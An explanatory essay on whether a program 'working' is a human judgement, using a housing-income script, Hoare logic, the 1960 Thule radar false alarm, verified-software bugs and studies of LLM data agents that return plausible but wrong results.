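# Is "Working" a Human Judgement? Correctness, Crashes and Wrong Outputs in Software and AI

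## The question and the terms it needs

Calling a program correct, or saying that it works, means comparing it with a standard. Computer scientists, engineers and philosophers disagree about what that standard is and where it comes from. Some find it in a written statement of what the program must do and some in the purposes of its users, while others think that a thing's own history can supply part of it. The disagreement becomes apparent when a program runs to the end, follows all its instructions and produces something useless. One natural reaction is that the machine has done nothing wrong, since it wants nothing, and that "working" and "free of errors" are purely human judgements about it.

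### One script in three versions

Suppose a city's housing office is about to set an income limit for rent support and wants to know what a typical household earns. It has a file with one row for each of 83,999 households. A programmer writes a short script that reads the file and prints the mean income.

Version A runs on a copy of the file that lacks the income column. The script looks for the column by name, does not find it, prints a message that the income column is missing, and stops.

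Version B runs on the same copy. Its programmer did not want the script to stop over small irregularities, so it falls back on the first column of numbers if there is no income column. In this file that column holds the row numbers. The average of the whole numbers from 1 to n is (n + 1)/2, which is 42,000 for 83,999 rows, so the script prints "Mean household income: 42,000", a plausible figure for an income.

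Version C runs on the complete file and prints "Mean household income: 61,300", which is the correct mean. But some very high incomes pull the mean up. Half the households earn less than 44,500, and the office needed this figure, the median.

Which version works? A programmer might well pick A, because it stopped with an accurate message when it could not use the file, but the office still has no figure. Version B ran exactly as its code specified. Version C did what its programmer intended and produced a true figure, but the office will still set the limit in the wrong place.

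Scripts like these now often come from large language models, programs trained on text that can also write code. An agent is such a model carrying out a task over several steps, running code and using tools. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) describes a case similar to version B. A model assumes that a column is named "age" when the file has "AGE_YRS", and its code contains checks that prevent a crash, so the result is an average age of 0.0. In this pattern, the model reads its output back, recognises that an average age cannot be zero and checks the column headings, but it would have had no such reason to check a figure of 42,000.

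*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers ran an existing data-analysis agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks (sets of test tasks with known answers) and examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of those runs (69.8%, or about 38% of all tasks), the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. In one example, the agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It did not specify which rows to match, so it produced a well-formed table of all 25 possible pairings. *Fail Loudly* traces such errors to wrong choices of source, scope or statistical definition, a category that includes the mistakes in both version B and version C.

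Database queries can also run without being right. In *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had one model write queries for 100 benchmark questions. With the plainest prompt, 84 of the queries ran and 20 returned the right answer. Of those 20, 11 came from a computation that failed the paper's check against the one the question called for. Version B could also be right by luck. In a city with 88,999 households and the same median, it would print 44,500, the number the office wanted. The sample is small and the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a modest one, so I would not assume these rates hold for stronger systems. But however often it happens, a query that runs and answers the wrong question is a problem for anyone who equates running with working.

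### Specification, requirement, fault, failure

A specification states what a program must do, and people judge the program's behaviour against it. For the script it might be one line: read the file and print the arithmetic mean of the income column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* uses the philosopher Raymond Turner's idea that a statement becomes a specification when someone gives it "correctness jurisdiction" over a thing. When a script doesn't match its specification, the programmer corrects the script, whereas a mapmaker whose map doesn't match the coastline corrects the map. Turner admits that this is an idealisation, since people also revise specifications that turn out to be too costly or to miss what the client meant.

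A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the program is in use. The housing office wants to know what a typical household earns. Version C meets its specification but fails this requirement, and comparing the code with the specification will not reveal the failure.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out a careful engineering vocabulary for things that go wrong. A failure is an event in which what a system delivers departs from correct service, and correct service means doing what people intend the system to do. A system can therefore fail in two ways. It may not comply with its specification, as with version B, or the specification may not adequately describe the system's function, as with version C. Avižienis and colleagues attribute the second kind of failure to a specification fault, and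 they concede that people may recognise it only afterwards, from its consequences. They write that such failures "can be subjective and disputable".

A fault is a flaw that can lead to a failure, and a bug is a fault in a program. Version B's bug is the fallback instruction. It can lie dormant for years, as long as every file has an income column, until the incomplete copy activates it. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one involves a good deal of choice. In version B, one could equally blame whoever exported the file without its income column. In version A, that export is the only plausible cause.

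"Error" is the loosest of these terms. Avižienis and colleagues use it only for the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. In version B, that would be the row numbers in memory where incomes should be. In ordinary speech, "error" means anything wrong with a program, its run or its output, and this sense suits a dispute about whether anything is wrong at all.

A crash is a run that ends early because the hardware, the operating system, the language or the program itself stops it. Version A crashes in this sense, even though its programmer planned the stop. A silent failure is a run that ends normally, with no warning, but delivers a wrong or useless result, as in versions B and C. People dispute whether the two differ in kind or only in how soon somebody notices. In the engineering literature, Avižienis and colleagues instead use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing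 at all, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

The last term is "test oracle", which means whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is right. It may be a specification, a reference program, a rule or a person. The choice of oracle determines which failures the tester finds. If the oracle is a second script that computes the mean independently, version B would fail and version C would pass. A clerk who knows how incomes are spread in the city might instead pass B and fail C, because 42,000 is much closer than 61,300 to what a typical household there earns.

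### Turing's two kinds of error

Turing (1950) drew an older distinction that does not match these terms exactly. Replying to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, he argued that it confuses two kinds of mistake. "Errors of functioning" come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. "Errors of conclusion" can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the machine's output. For example, a machine that types out equations or English sentences commits an error of conclusion when it types a false one. Turing noted that a machine might do nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly, and that a machine that draws general conclusions from observations must also be expected to make mistakes occasionally.

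Philosophers who deny that machines make mistakes tend to have abstract machines in mind, which Turing called mathematical fictions. An abstract machine has no wires that could break, so by definition it cannot make errors of functioning, but it can still make errors of conclusion.

None of the three versions of the script makes an error of functioning, which would require a fault in the computer itself, such as a memory cell flipping a digit during the sum. Version B makes an error of conclusion because it prints a false sentence. Version A prints a true message. Version C also prints a true sentence, so by Turing's wording it makes no error of either kind.

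The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the distinction more broadly, attributing errors of conclusion to correct abstract machines that still fail at their tasks, for instance because the specification did not express what the users required. On that reading, version C does err. Turing's reading requires only that the output have a meaning, while the broader one also requires a purpose that the output should serve. Neither settles how to treat the fallback instruction in version B, which the hardware executes faithfully. The machine did what its design laid down if the program counts as part of that design, but not if the design is what the programmer was trying to achieve.

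### Two senses of "semantic"

Talk of attaching a meaning to the output can mislead, because programs already have a meaning in another sense. A programming language has a formal semantics, a set of rules that fix what each construction does. Take the assignment x := E. Its rule tells an abstract machine to work out the value of the expression E and to store that value under the name x, which turns the machine's current state into a new one. Rules of this kind add up to a meaning for the whole program, which computer scientists write as

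⟨P, s⟩ ⇓ s′

and read as: program P, started in state s, ends in state s′. For version B on the incomplete file, the upshot is that n rows go in and (n + 1)/2 comes out. Households and money appear nowhere in that description, and by the rules of the language everything is in order.

The other sense concerns what an output means to people, such as 42,000 meaning a household's income. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports an example from the philosopher Mark Sprevak that shows how much the two senses can differ. One program adds Arabic numerals and another adds Roman numerals. Both compute addition, but inspecting their code will not always reveal this, because somebody has to read "14" and "XIV" as the same number. The terminology adds to the confusion. Some philosophers call the description in terms of the machine's own operations "syntactic" and keep "semantic" for a program's link with the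 world, while computer scientists call a program's behaviour "semantic" to distinguish it from the program's text.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as returning the mean of every list of numbers. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have. The theorem concerns properties that are "semantic" only in the formal sense of describing a program's behaviour. It therefore limits the automatic checking of programs in general, but has no bearing on whether 42,000 is a believable income or whether the office should have asked for the median.

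### What "purely human" could mean

Somebody who calls "working" a purely human judgement may be answering any of three questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is who sets the standard. For the script, the programmer wrote "mean", the office had "typical" in mind, and a housing law may define income in a way that neither of them looked up. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal by Alessandro Buda and Giuseppe Primiero that counts designers, users, sellers and policy makers among those whose demands help determine correct use. These are all people. It is harder to say whether a standard could also come from somewhere else, such as a process of selection that nobody directs.

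Who can apply the standard once it exists is a separate question. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed a personal-assistant agent system in daily operation. The system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of single parts) and 827 automatic rule checks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, and the tests and checks reported no problem during most of the incidents. The study covers only one system, and its count is skewed towards failures that tests miss, because a failure that a test stops never becomes a silent one. It is good evidence that people noticed failures those tests missed, but it does little to show that no test could have caught them.

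Machines can apply part of a standard. Yan and colleagues built a software layer that checks some of an agent's steps against the data. For example, if a complete list of the values in a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", the software rejects a search for "United States" and returns the values it found. This system made 289 silent errors over the same 1,054 tasks, compared with 405 for DS-STAR. Errors in the choice of data or scope fell only slightly, from 17.6% to 15.6% of delivered results. These errors are the most similar to misreading what the question was about, and the software leaves that interpretation to the language model.

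Another question is whether the verdict is a matter of fact once somebody has set the standard. People invented the mile and the minute, and decided that running a mile in under four minutes mattered. Whether a given runner has done it is still not up to them, and they can check with a stopwatch. "Version C printed the mean of the income column" seems to be a fact of the same sort. Version A is harder to judge because the one-line specification required the script to print a mean but gave no instruction for a file without incomes. One reader can hold that A broke the specification, and another that the specification never covered such a file. Until somebody fills that gap, there may be no fact that makes either reader right.

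## The view that a program works when it meets its specification

According to one widespread view, a program works when it does what its specification requires. Turner (2018), in *Varieties of Correctness*, equates the two when he writes of software that "does not work, does not conform to its specification". Those who hold this view accept that people choose the specification. But once it is chosen, they argue, whether a program meets it is a matter of fact, like a runner's time over a mile.

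### Correctness as a relation

The claim has an exact form. Let f be the set of all pairs of input and output that a program can produce, and let f* be the set of all pairs that its specification accepts. Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, a survey of computing that trades accuracy for energy, call f correct when every pair in f is also in f*:

∀i, o. (i, o) ∈ f ⇒ (i, o) ∈ f*

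The formula has no term for users, programmers or anybody's satisfaction. It does depend on the semantics of the programming language, the rules that fix what the program does and therefore which pairs are in f. As Turner argues, there would be no notion of correctness without a semantics.

Whoever writes down f* must also decide how to treat the file without incomes, which made version A of the housing script hard to judge. If f* contains no pair for that file, any output is wrong, including version A's accurate message. If f* accepts every output for it, both versions pass. If f* accepts only an error message, version A passes and version B fails. People have to choose one of these options, but their choice then settles whether each version handles the file correctly.

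A specification can allow a range of outputs and still define that range exactly. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues ran a step counter on readings from a motion sensor, then replaced 5% of the readings with zeros to imitate a failing sensor. The count stayed close to the original 19 steps. Whether the difference is an error depends on how wide a margin the specification, f*, allows.

The specification has to come from somewhere other than the program. Much of the work that Stanley-Marbell and colleagues survey treats an existing program as its own specification, so that f* = f. This is a sensible way to check that a copy that uses fewer resources behaves like the original, but it makes any original correct by definition, including version B.

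### An empty list is always sorted

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no neighbouring items in the wrong order.

Adding "and contains exactly the input's items" rules this program out. "Exactly" has to mean that each item occurs as often as it did in the input. Otherwise a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet the specification. With both clauses, each list of numbers has only one acceptable output. The specification doesn't prescribe a method or set a time limit, so a program that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers is also correct.

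A defender of the view has to say that the empty-list program was correct for the first specification. That sounds perverse, but it rightly places the mistake in the specification. The programmer who wrote it left something out, and no amount of work on the code would have revealed the omission.

### Programs that never finish

The usual notation for such claims goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). The paper's first sentence, which Tušil quotes in *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper*, calls programming "an exact science" because one can in principle deduce everything a program will do from its text. In the form that most textbooks now use, a Hoare triple looks like this:

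{P} C {Q}

In the triple {P} C {Q}, P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1} holds because replacing x with x + 1 in the postcondition gives x + 1 ≥ 1, which is equivalent to the precondition, x ≥ 0.

Preconditions strongly affect who gets the blame. If the precondition is "the file has an income column", version B of the housing script is correct, because it prints the mean for any such file. Whoever supplied a file that broke the precondition is then to blame for the 42,000.

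The words "and C finishes" matter as well. A triple of this kind expresses partial correctness: if the program gives an answer, the answer is right. Total correctness also requires that the program finish. Hoare's approach has a rule for loops that shows how large the difference is. Let I be an invariant, meaning a statement that stays true through every pass of the loop. Then:

if {I ∧ B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I ∧ ¬B}

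When the loop ends, the invariant still holds and the loop's condition B is false. Now take the loop "while true, do nothing", with the invariant "true". Doing nothing preserves the invariant, so the rule yields the postcondition "true and not true". Every statement follows from this contradiction, including "the list is in ascending order". A program that never halts is therefore partially correct for every specification. In terms of sets, its f is empty, and the empty set is a subset of any f*. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that a program has at least one output for every input.

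Anyone who equates working with meeting a specification should mean total correctness. It can be very hard to find out whether a program is totally correct. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Suppose a program tries 1, 3, 5 and so on until it finds an odd perfect number, and then prints it. Anything it prints will be right, so it is partially correct. It is totally correct only if it also halts, which requires that an odd perfect number exists. Whether one exists is a question of arithmetic, and the answer doesn't depend on what the programmer or the customer thinks.

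### Where a specification gets its authority

If meeting a specification is a matter of fact, what makes something a specification in the first place? Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, starts from the definition of the greatest common divisor: z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. This is a piece of mathematics, and by itself it specifies nothing. It becomes a specification only when somebody gives it correctness jurisdiction over a program. The program P then has to satisfy

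∀x, y, z. P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)

so that whatever P returns for x and y really is their greatest common divisor.

Turner then imagines somebody who finds the same program on a scrap of paper, runs it on a few numbers and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The guess uses the same formula, but if a later run gives a different result, the guess was wrong. The program has not malfunctioned and stays as it is. The mismatch between program and formula is a fact in both cases, but whether it counts as a fault in the program depends on what somebody has decided to hold fixed. This concedes something important to those who call working a human judgement, though less than they usually want.

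The decision often comes late. Developers interview clients, form a theory of what the clients need, and revise it whenever it turns out to be wrong. When they stop revising and start building, the theory has, in Wittgenstein's phrase, "hardened into a rule". Not everyone accepts this picture. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, replies to Turner that programs need not have purposes at all. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found no single agreed meaning of "specification" that stands up to close scrutiny.

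The same relation repeats inside a computer system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Giuseppe Primiero distinguishes six levels of abstraction: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and physical execution. On Turner's account, each level is the specification for the one below. The algorithm has to do what the specification requires, the source code has to carry out the algorithm, and so on down to the electrical circuits. Primiero adds that a flaw can enter at any level and pass to the levels below, so he counts a system as correct only if every level is a correct implementation.

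The specification is in turn judged against the intention behind it. Version C of the housing script fails only at this step, because "print the mean" does not express what the office wanted to know. There is no further standard to judge the intention against. Each of these comparisons may be objective, but the final standard exists because some person or group wants something.

### Proofs that nobody reads, machines that break

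In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to Hoare's programme on the grounds that proofs about programs are not like proofs in mathematics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia presents their argument, an expert can take in a good mathematical proof and see why the conclusion follows, whereas a correctness proof is long, cumbersome and explains little. No human can take in such a proof, so a program has to check it, and then somebody has to ask whether that program is correct.

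Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord replied in 2007 that a proof checker can be a fairly small program, much easier to verify than the software it is used on. This is a good reply, but small checkers have bugs too. In Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, a core called the kernel has to approve every proof. On 25 July 2026 somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about a simple sequence of numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's kernel and an independent checker accepted it. Three days later a programmer traced the result to a bug in the kernel. In September the security firm Trail of Bits reported another Lean bug in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1 and let through a bogus proof of the theorem that was short enough to fit in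 a screenshot.

These cases support De Millo and colleagues on the question of trust, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that correctness is a fact. Saying that Lean accepted a bogus proof implies that there was a right answer and Lean got it wrong. Their objection is about how people come to know that a program is correct.

James Fetzer's 1988 objection goes further. A proof can show that a program, taken as a mathematical object, meets its specification, but not that a physical computer running it will do so, because wires break and memory cells flip. Turner accepts this and distinguishes two kinds of correctness. If P is the abstract program, the formula about greatest common divisors is a mathematical claim that somebody may be able to prove. If P is the physical process of running the program, it is an empirical claim that only experiments can support. Running the program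 tests it together with the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra also observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

Fetzer seems right about what proofs can do. But an empirical claim is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it, so people who hold this view can accept his objection if they give up certainty that a program meets its specification.

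### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar had detected its own signals reflected from the moon, which had risen. It took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false, according to *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. Accounts differ on whether the staff stayed calm or came close to panic, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War*. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reported that the radars met every specification and had "worked too well" on this occasion.

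*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with this episode and makes probably the best-known argument against the view. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, pointed out that every program relies on a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world it deals with. For example, traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model of traffic, and cyclists sometimes wait a long time at them because bicycles contain too little metal. The specification uses the same model as the program, so a proof of correctness shows only that the program matches the specification, not that either matches the world. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call this correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead. He argued that even if somebody had proved the 1960 software correct, there is no reason to think they would have considered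 the moon.

Smith's smaller example is a program that must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith also tried to specify a refrigerator. It should keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees and use no more than 200 watts, but presumably it should also not throw objects across the kitchen when somebody opens the door. It is also unclear whether the refrigerator has failed to meet its specification if a customer puts a running toaster inside and complains about the temperature.

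Smith conceded that trying to prove a program correct often reveals mistakes in the specification. *KVerus* (2026), which describes an AI system that writes proofs for programs in the language Rust, gives an example. Proof attempts for one function kept failing, and a human expert discovered that the specification lacked two necessary conditions. Failed proofs can expose such mistakes, but this would not have helped at Thule, where the program could have perfectly met a specification that wrongly assumed only missiles reflect radar.

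Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson (1997), in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, offer a way to say exactly where such a case goes wrong. They separate what is true of the world anyway from what people want to be true. Let K be the relevant facts about the world, S the specification and R the requirement. The developers have done their job if

K, S ⊢ R

that is, if the facts and the specification together entail the requirement. For false alarms at Thule, a simplified version might run as follows. R: the station raises an alarm only if missiles are coming. S: the system raises an alarm only if strong echoes return from something rising over the horizon. K: only missiles return such echoes. R does follow from K and S, and as far as anyone knows the system did what S required. But K was false.

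The factoring program went wrong in a different way, because the entailment itself fails. "A × B = C" does not imply that the factors are of any interest. A logician could have found that mistake by reasoning alone, but finding the one at Thule required knowing that the moon returns radar echoes, which nobody could have deduced from the documents. Version C of the housing script resembles Thule, because its specification serves the office only if the mean income is close to what a typical household earns, which is not true in that city.

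A defender of the view can still say that the warning system was correct and that its designers held a false belief about the sky. This diagnosis is accurate, and more useful than saying only that the system failed. It is much harder to say that the system worked that night. "Correct" can still describe a program that meets its specification, but the view also holds that such a program works, and Thule is strong evidence against that.

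The schema also leaves open whose requirement R should be. Smith asks whose intention counts if "correct" means "as intended". In his example, the public wants peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one.

### Bugs in verified software

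Software with machine-checked proofs gives some evidence of how well programs that meet their specifications work in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of these made servers crash or hang. Three were in the verification tools, including one that let a tool report success for any program if the prover behind it had crashed.

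The remaining two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never understood the guarantee to include "exactly once". The proof could not settle whether this was a bug, because the dispute was about what the system was for.

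In more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistake in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. Mature unverified systems had many such mistakes. The verified systems were research prototypes, so the results don't generalise far. But where the specification applied, the proofs seem to have prevented the mistakes they were meant to rule out.

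AI agents now write both programs and proofs, and the pattern has held up so far. A team of ten agents produced lean-zip, a file-compression program, along with proofs in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged, just as the empty list counted as sorted. In April 2026 the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attack on lean-zip by another AI agent, which ran the program about 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on, and a crash in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.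 A 156-byte archive labelled as containing several exabytes caused the crash.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports on a larger collection of security software, nearly all of it written by AI agents. Proof software established all 49,280 required statements, all but a few automatically. One module still derived its encryption keys wrongly because the agent had swapped two fields in the formula prescribed by SSH, a standard for secure connections. When the module connected to OpenSSH, an independent implementation, the opening exchange succeeded but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the faulty module would have communicated with each other without error. In another module, an encoder was correct for the smallest setting but wrong for the larger ones.

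For these two faulty modules, the agents had proved only that no run-time errors occur, such as a number growing too large for its storage. Nobody had specified which keys or which encoding the modules should compute, so the specification they met required little more than not crashing. Their faults therefore don't show that proofs of correctness failed. Philipp had stronger proofs for some other parts, including the AES cipher, where the specification did describe the result.

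A fuller specification can also be wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with specifications written by people. They judged 80 of the specifications to be arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all 80 findings. A common mistake was writing "the input is valid and the output is right" instead of "if the input is valid, then the output is right". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid. Other specifications were too weak. Three AI systems produced programs and valid proofs for 34, 33 and 24 of the problems with flawed specifications, so those programs provably meet specifications that don't express what was intended. In 13 further cases, the specification was sound, but the problem's description allowed another reasonable reading.

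Specifications are still useful. *SWE-Proof* (2026) supplies formal specifications for 500 repairs to real software from a widely used benchmark, and for some repairs from a second one. The benchmarks' own hidden tests missed about a quarter of the defects that verification caught. AI agents solved far more of the tasks when they were given a correct specification. They gained nothing when they had to write the specification themselves, because they left out some of the behaviour the task required.

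## The view that software never malfunctions and only its makers err

When version B of the housing script prints 42,000, it is following the fallback that its programmer wrote. Some philosophers and safety engineers conclude that the programmer made a mistake and the software did not malfunction. They can still agree that version B is incorrect, because it departs from its specification. A map with a misplaced coastline is also incorrect, but nobody would say it has broken down.

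### Where a computation can go wrong

The philosophical version of this view grew out of a classification of miscomputations (computations that go wrong) in Fresco and Primiero's *Miscomputation* (2013). The classification follows the levels of abstraction from intention down to physical execution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it as having four kinds.

A mistake is a description that is inconsistent or invalid in itself. The housing office would make one at the level of intention if it asked for a script that always prints a figure but prints none when incomes are missing. A failure is a mismatch between levels, such as between intention and specification in version C or between specification and algorithm in version B. Slips arise lower down, when somebody writes the algorithm out as code. A missing bracket breaks the syntax of the language, and using a variable before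 it has a value breaks its semantic rules. An operational malfunction is a fault in the physical machine and corresponds to Turing's errors of functioning. ("Failure" has a different meaning here from the one Avižienis and colleagues give it, since they use it for an event.)

Fresco and Primiero point out that "malfunction", as philosophers normally apply it to manufactured things, covers only one type of miscomputation. They attribute design errors to an outside agent, the system's producer. The next question was whether software itself could ever malfunction.

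### Dysfunction and misfunction

In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) compare software with motors, cameras and ovens. Their argument relies on the distinction between a type, such as a model of car, and its tokens, the individual cars. For software, the type is the compiled program and each installed copy is a token.

A token, meaning an individual item, dysfunctions if it is less reliable or less effective at its job than one can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it sometimes fails to start the car, while other motors of its type do not. A cheap dart gun that often misses does not dysfunction if all guns of that model miss as often. If a model of pen writes badly on most paper, the model is poorly designed, but no individual pen dysfunctions.

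A token misfunctions if it can do its job but also does harm. Some Olympus cameras, for example, took good pictures but overheated and could burn the user. More precisely, using the token must produce a side effect that is a reason not to use it and that normal tokens of the same type do not produce. A whole type is compared with other possible types that do the same job. A model of oven that scorches the floor misfunctions because other ovens cook without doing so. A petrol car does not misfunction by polluting as long as no comparable alternative is available.

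One objection is that a camera's function is to take pictures without burning anyone, so a camera that overheats dysfunctions. Floridi and colleagues reply that a list of everything a camera must not do would never end. Smith's refrigerator example raises the same problem.

They then defend three theses about software:

1. **A software token cannot dysfunction.** Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies x by y but writes one that adds them. Given 3 and 4, every copy returns 7 instead of 12. As long as the hardware is sound, no copy is worse than any other, so none falls below what one can expect of its type. If the programmer's code was right and the compiler (the program that translates code for the machine) got it wrong, the fault lies in the compiler, and the same argument applies to that.
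2. **A software token does not misfunction in isolation.** In 2008 a patch for the online game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a file that the operating system needs to start up. Several thousand computers would not start. Floridi and colleagues argue that every copy of the patch had the flaw, so there were no normal copies to compare a bad one with.
3. **A software type can misfunction, but only by comparison.** Imagine that Microsoft Word restarts whenever a user types some English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, and that OpenOffice Writer handles this without trouble. Word then misfunctions as a type. If Word were the only word processor in the world, one could still compare it with a possible program that meets the same general requirements without restarting.

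Floridi and colleagues doubt that even the third case is a genuine malfunction, because one can always trace it to an error in the design or the specification.

The argument is right that software differs from most other products. Copies of a program are normally identical, whereas motors from the same factory can have individual defects. But this difference alone does not show that the adding program has not malfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues hold that, strictly, a copy of that program should be judged against x + y, the function it actually computes. Every program would pass that test, because it treats the program as its own specification.

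They also allow a wider comparison for cameras. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, they accept that the model could be called dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. The adding program could likewise be compared with multiplication programs in general, and it would do very badly. They already make this wider comparison when discussing Word's side effects, and it is hard to see why it should not also apply when a program fails at its main job.

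### An AND gate that turns into an OR gate

Floridi and colleagues still accept that a hardware fault can cause a physical miscomputation. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, rejects this as well and argues that there are only hardware problems and programming errors.

Dewhurst's main example is a logic gate, a small circuit that combines two signals. Suppose each input is either 0 or 5 volts, and the gate gives a high output when their sum exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 7 volts, both inputs must be high, so the gate computes AND. If wear lowers the threshold to 3 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate computes OR.

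Dewhurst argues that the worn gate doesn't compute the wrong thing, although most people would say it does. On Dewhurst's mechanistic account, computing means transforming inputs according to a rule that the machine's physical structure embodies. The gate has no access to its designer's intentions, and its structure has changed, so it now follows a different rule perfectly. A computer that catches fire doesn't miscompute either, because it no longer computes at all. Dewhurst does call the worn gate a malfunctioning component, but thinks it misleading to use the same name for this physical malfunction and a programming error, because they require different remedies.

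This argument makes "computing correctly" uninformative, because if the rule is whatever the structure embodies at the moment, no behaviour could ever break it. If a memory cell flips once during a sum and then works normally for years, Dewhurst would presumably have to say that the computer followed a different rule for an instant and then returned to the old one. That is consistent, but anyone explaining the wrong total still has to mention the rule the machine was supposed to follow.

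The philosopher Chris Tucker distinguishes a mechanism's proper function, what it is supposed to do, from its actual function, what it does. For Tucker, a miscomputation is a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst grants that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputations, but wants to reserve the word "computation" for actual functions. Since they agree on what the mechanism does, their dispute seems to be mostly about words.

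The dispute also rests on whether computation must involve representation. If a computer's states represent things such as household incomes, a hardware fault could make them misrepresent those things, and Dewhurst concedes that this might count as a miscomputation. Dewhurst rejects that account of computation in favour of a mechanistic one, so the argument against miscomputation depends on how strong the case for the mechanistic account is.

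### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have a practical reason to say that software never fails. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails*, a blog post on accident analysis, defines a failure as a component ceasing to do what its designers built it to do, as when a fan blade snaps or a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory. A design error is always present in the design, even if nobody notices it until there is an accident. Software is pure design on this account, so it can contain errors but cannot fail.

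The Mars Climate Orbiter burned up in 1999 because one software module gave impulses in pound-seconds and the rest of the system read them as newton-seconds. The real impulses were therefore about 4.45 times as large as the values the rest of the system used. No module went from working to broken during the flight, since the mismatch had been there from the start. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in a similar way in 1996. Its inertial reference system, which supplied navigation data, sent out a diagnostic pattern when it shut down. Programmers had designed the software that steered the nozzles to treat every signal from that system as navigation data, so it acted on the pattern and the rocket lost control.

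This way of speaking is meant to make analysts look for such interactions. Entropic Thoughts describes a team that lists what can fail in a database over a year: the computer (6%), the power supply (1%), the network (9%) and the database software, which may fill the disk with logs (4%). The total is 20%. The team adds a second server and calculates that the probability of both failing together is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or once in 25 years. But the same commands may fill both disks with logs, so the failures are not independent. Both servers may also start acting as the primary server and accept conflicting data. This can happen without anything breaking, so the team's calculation leaves it out. Entropic Thoughts recommends methods such as STPA, which examine how the parts of a system interact as well as how each can fail.

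Some evidence suggests that analysts need this advice. According to *tl;dr* (2024), a National Academies study attributed only 3% of software accidents to bugs and the rest to usability problems and a poor understanding of requirements. The figure covers only accidents, and everyday errors may have other causes. It also depends on what counts as a bug, which is unclear in cases like the orbiter's units.

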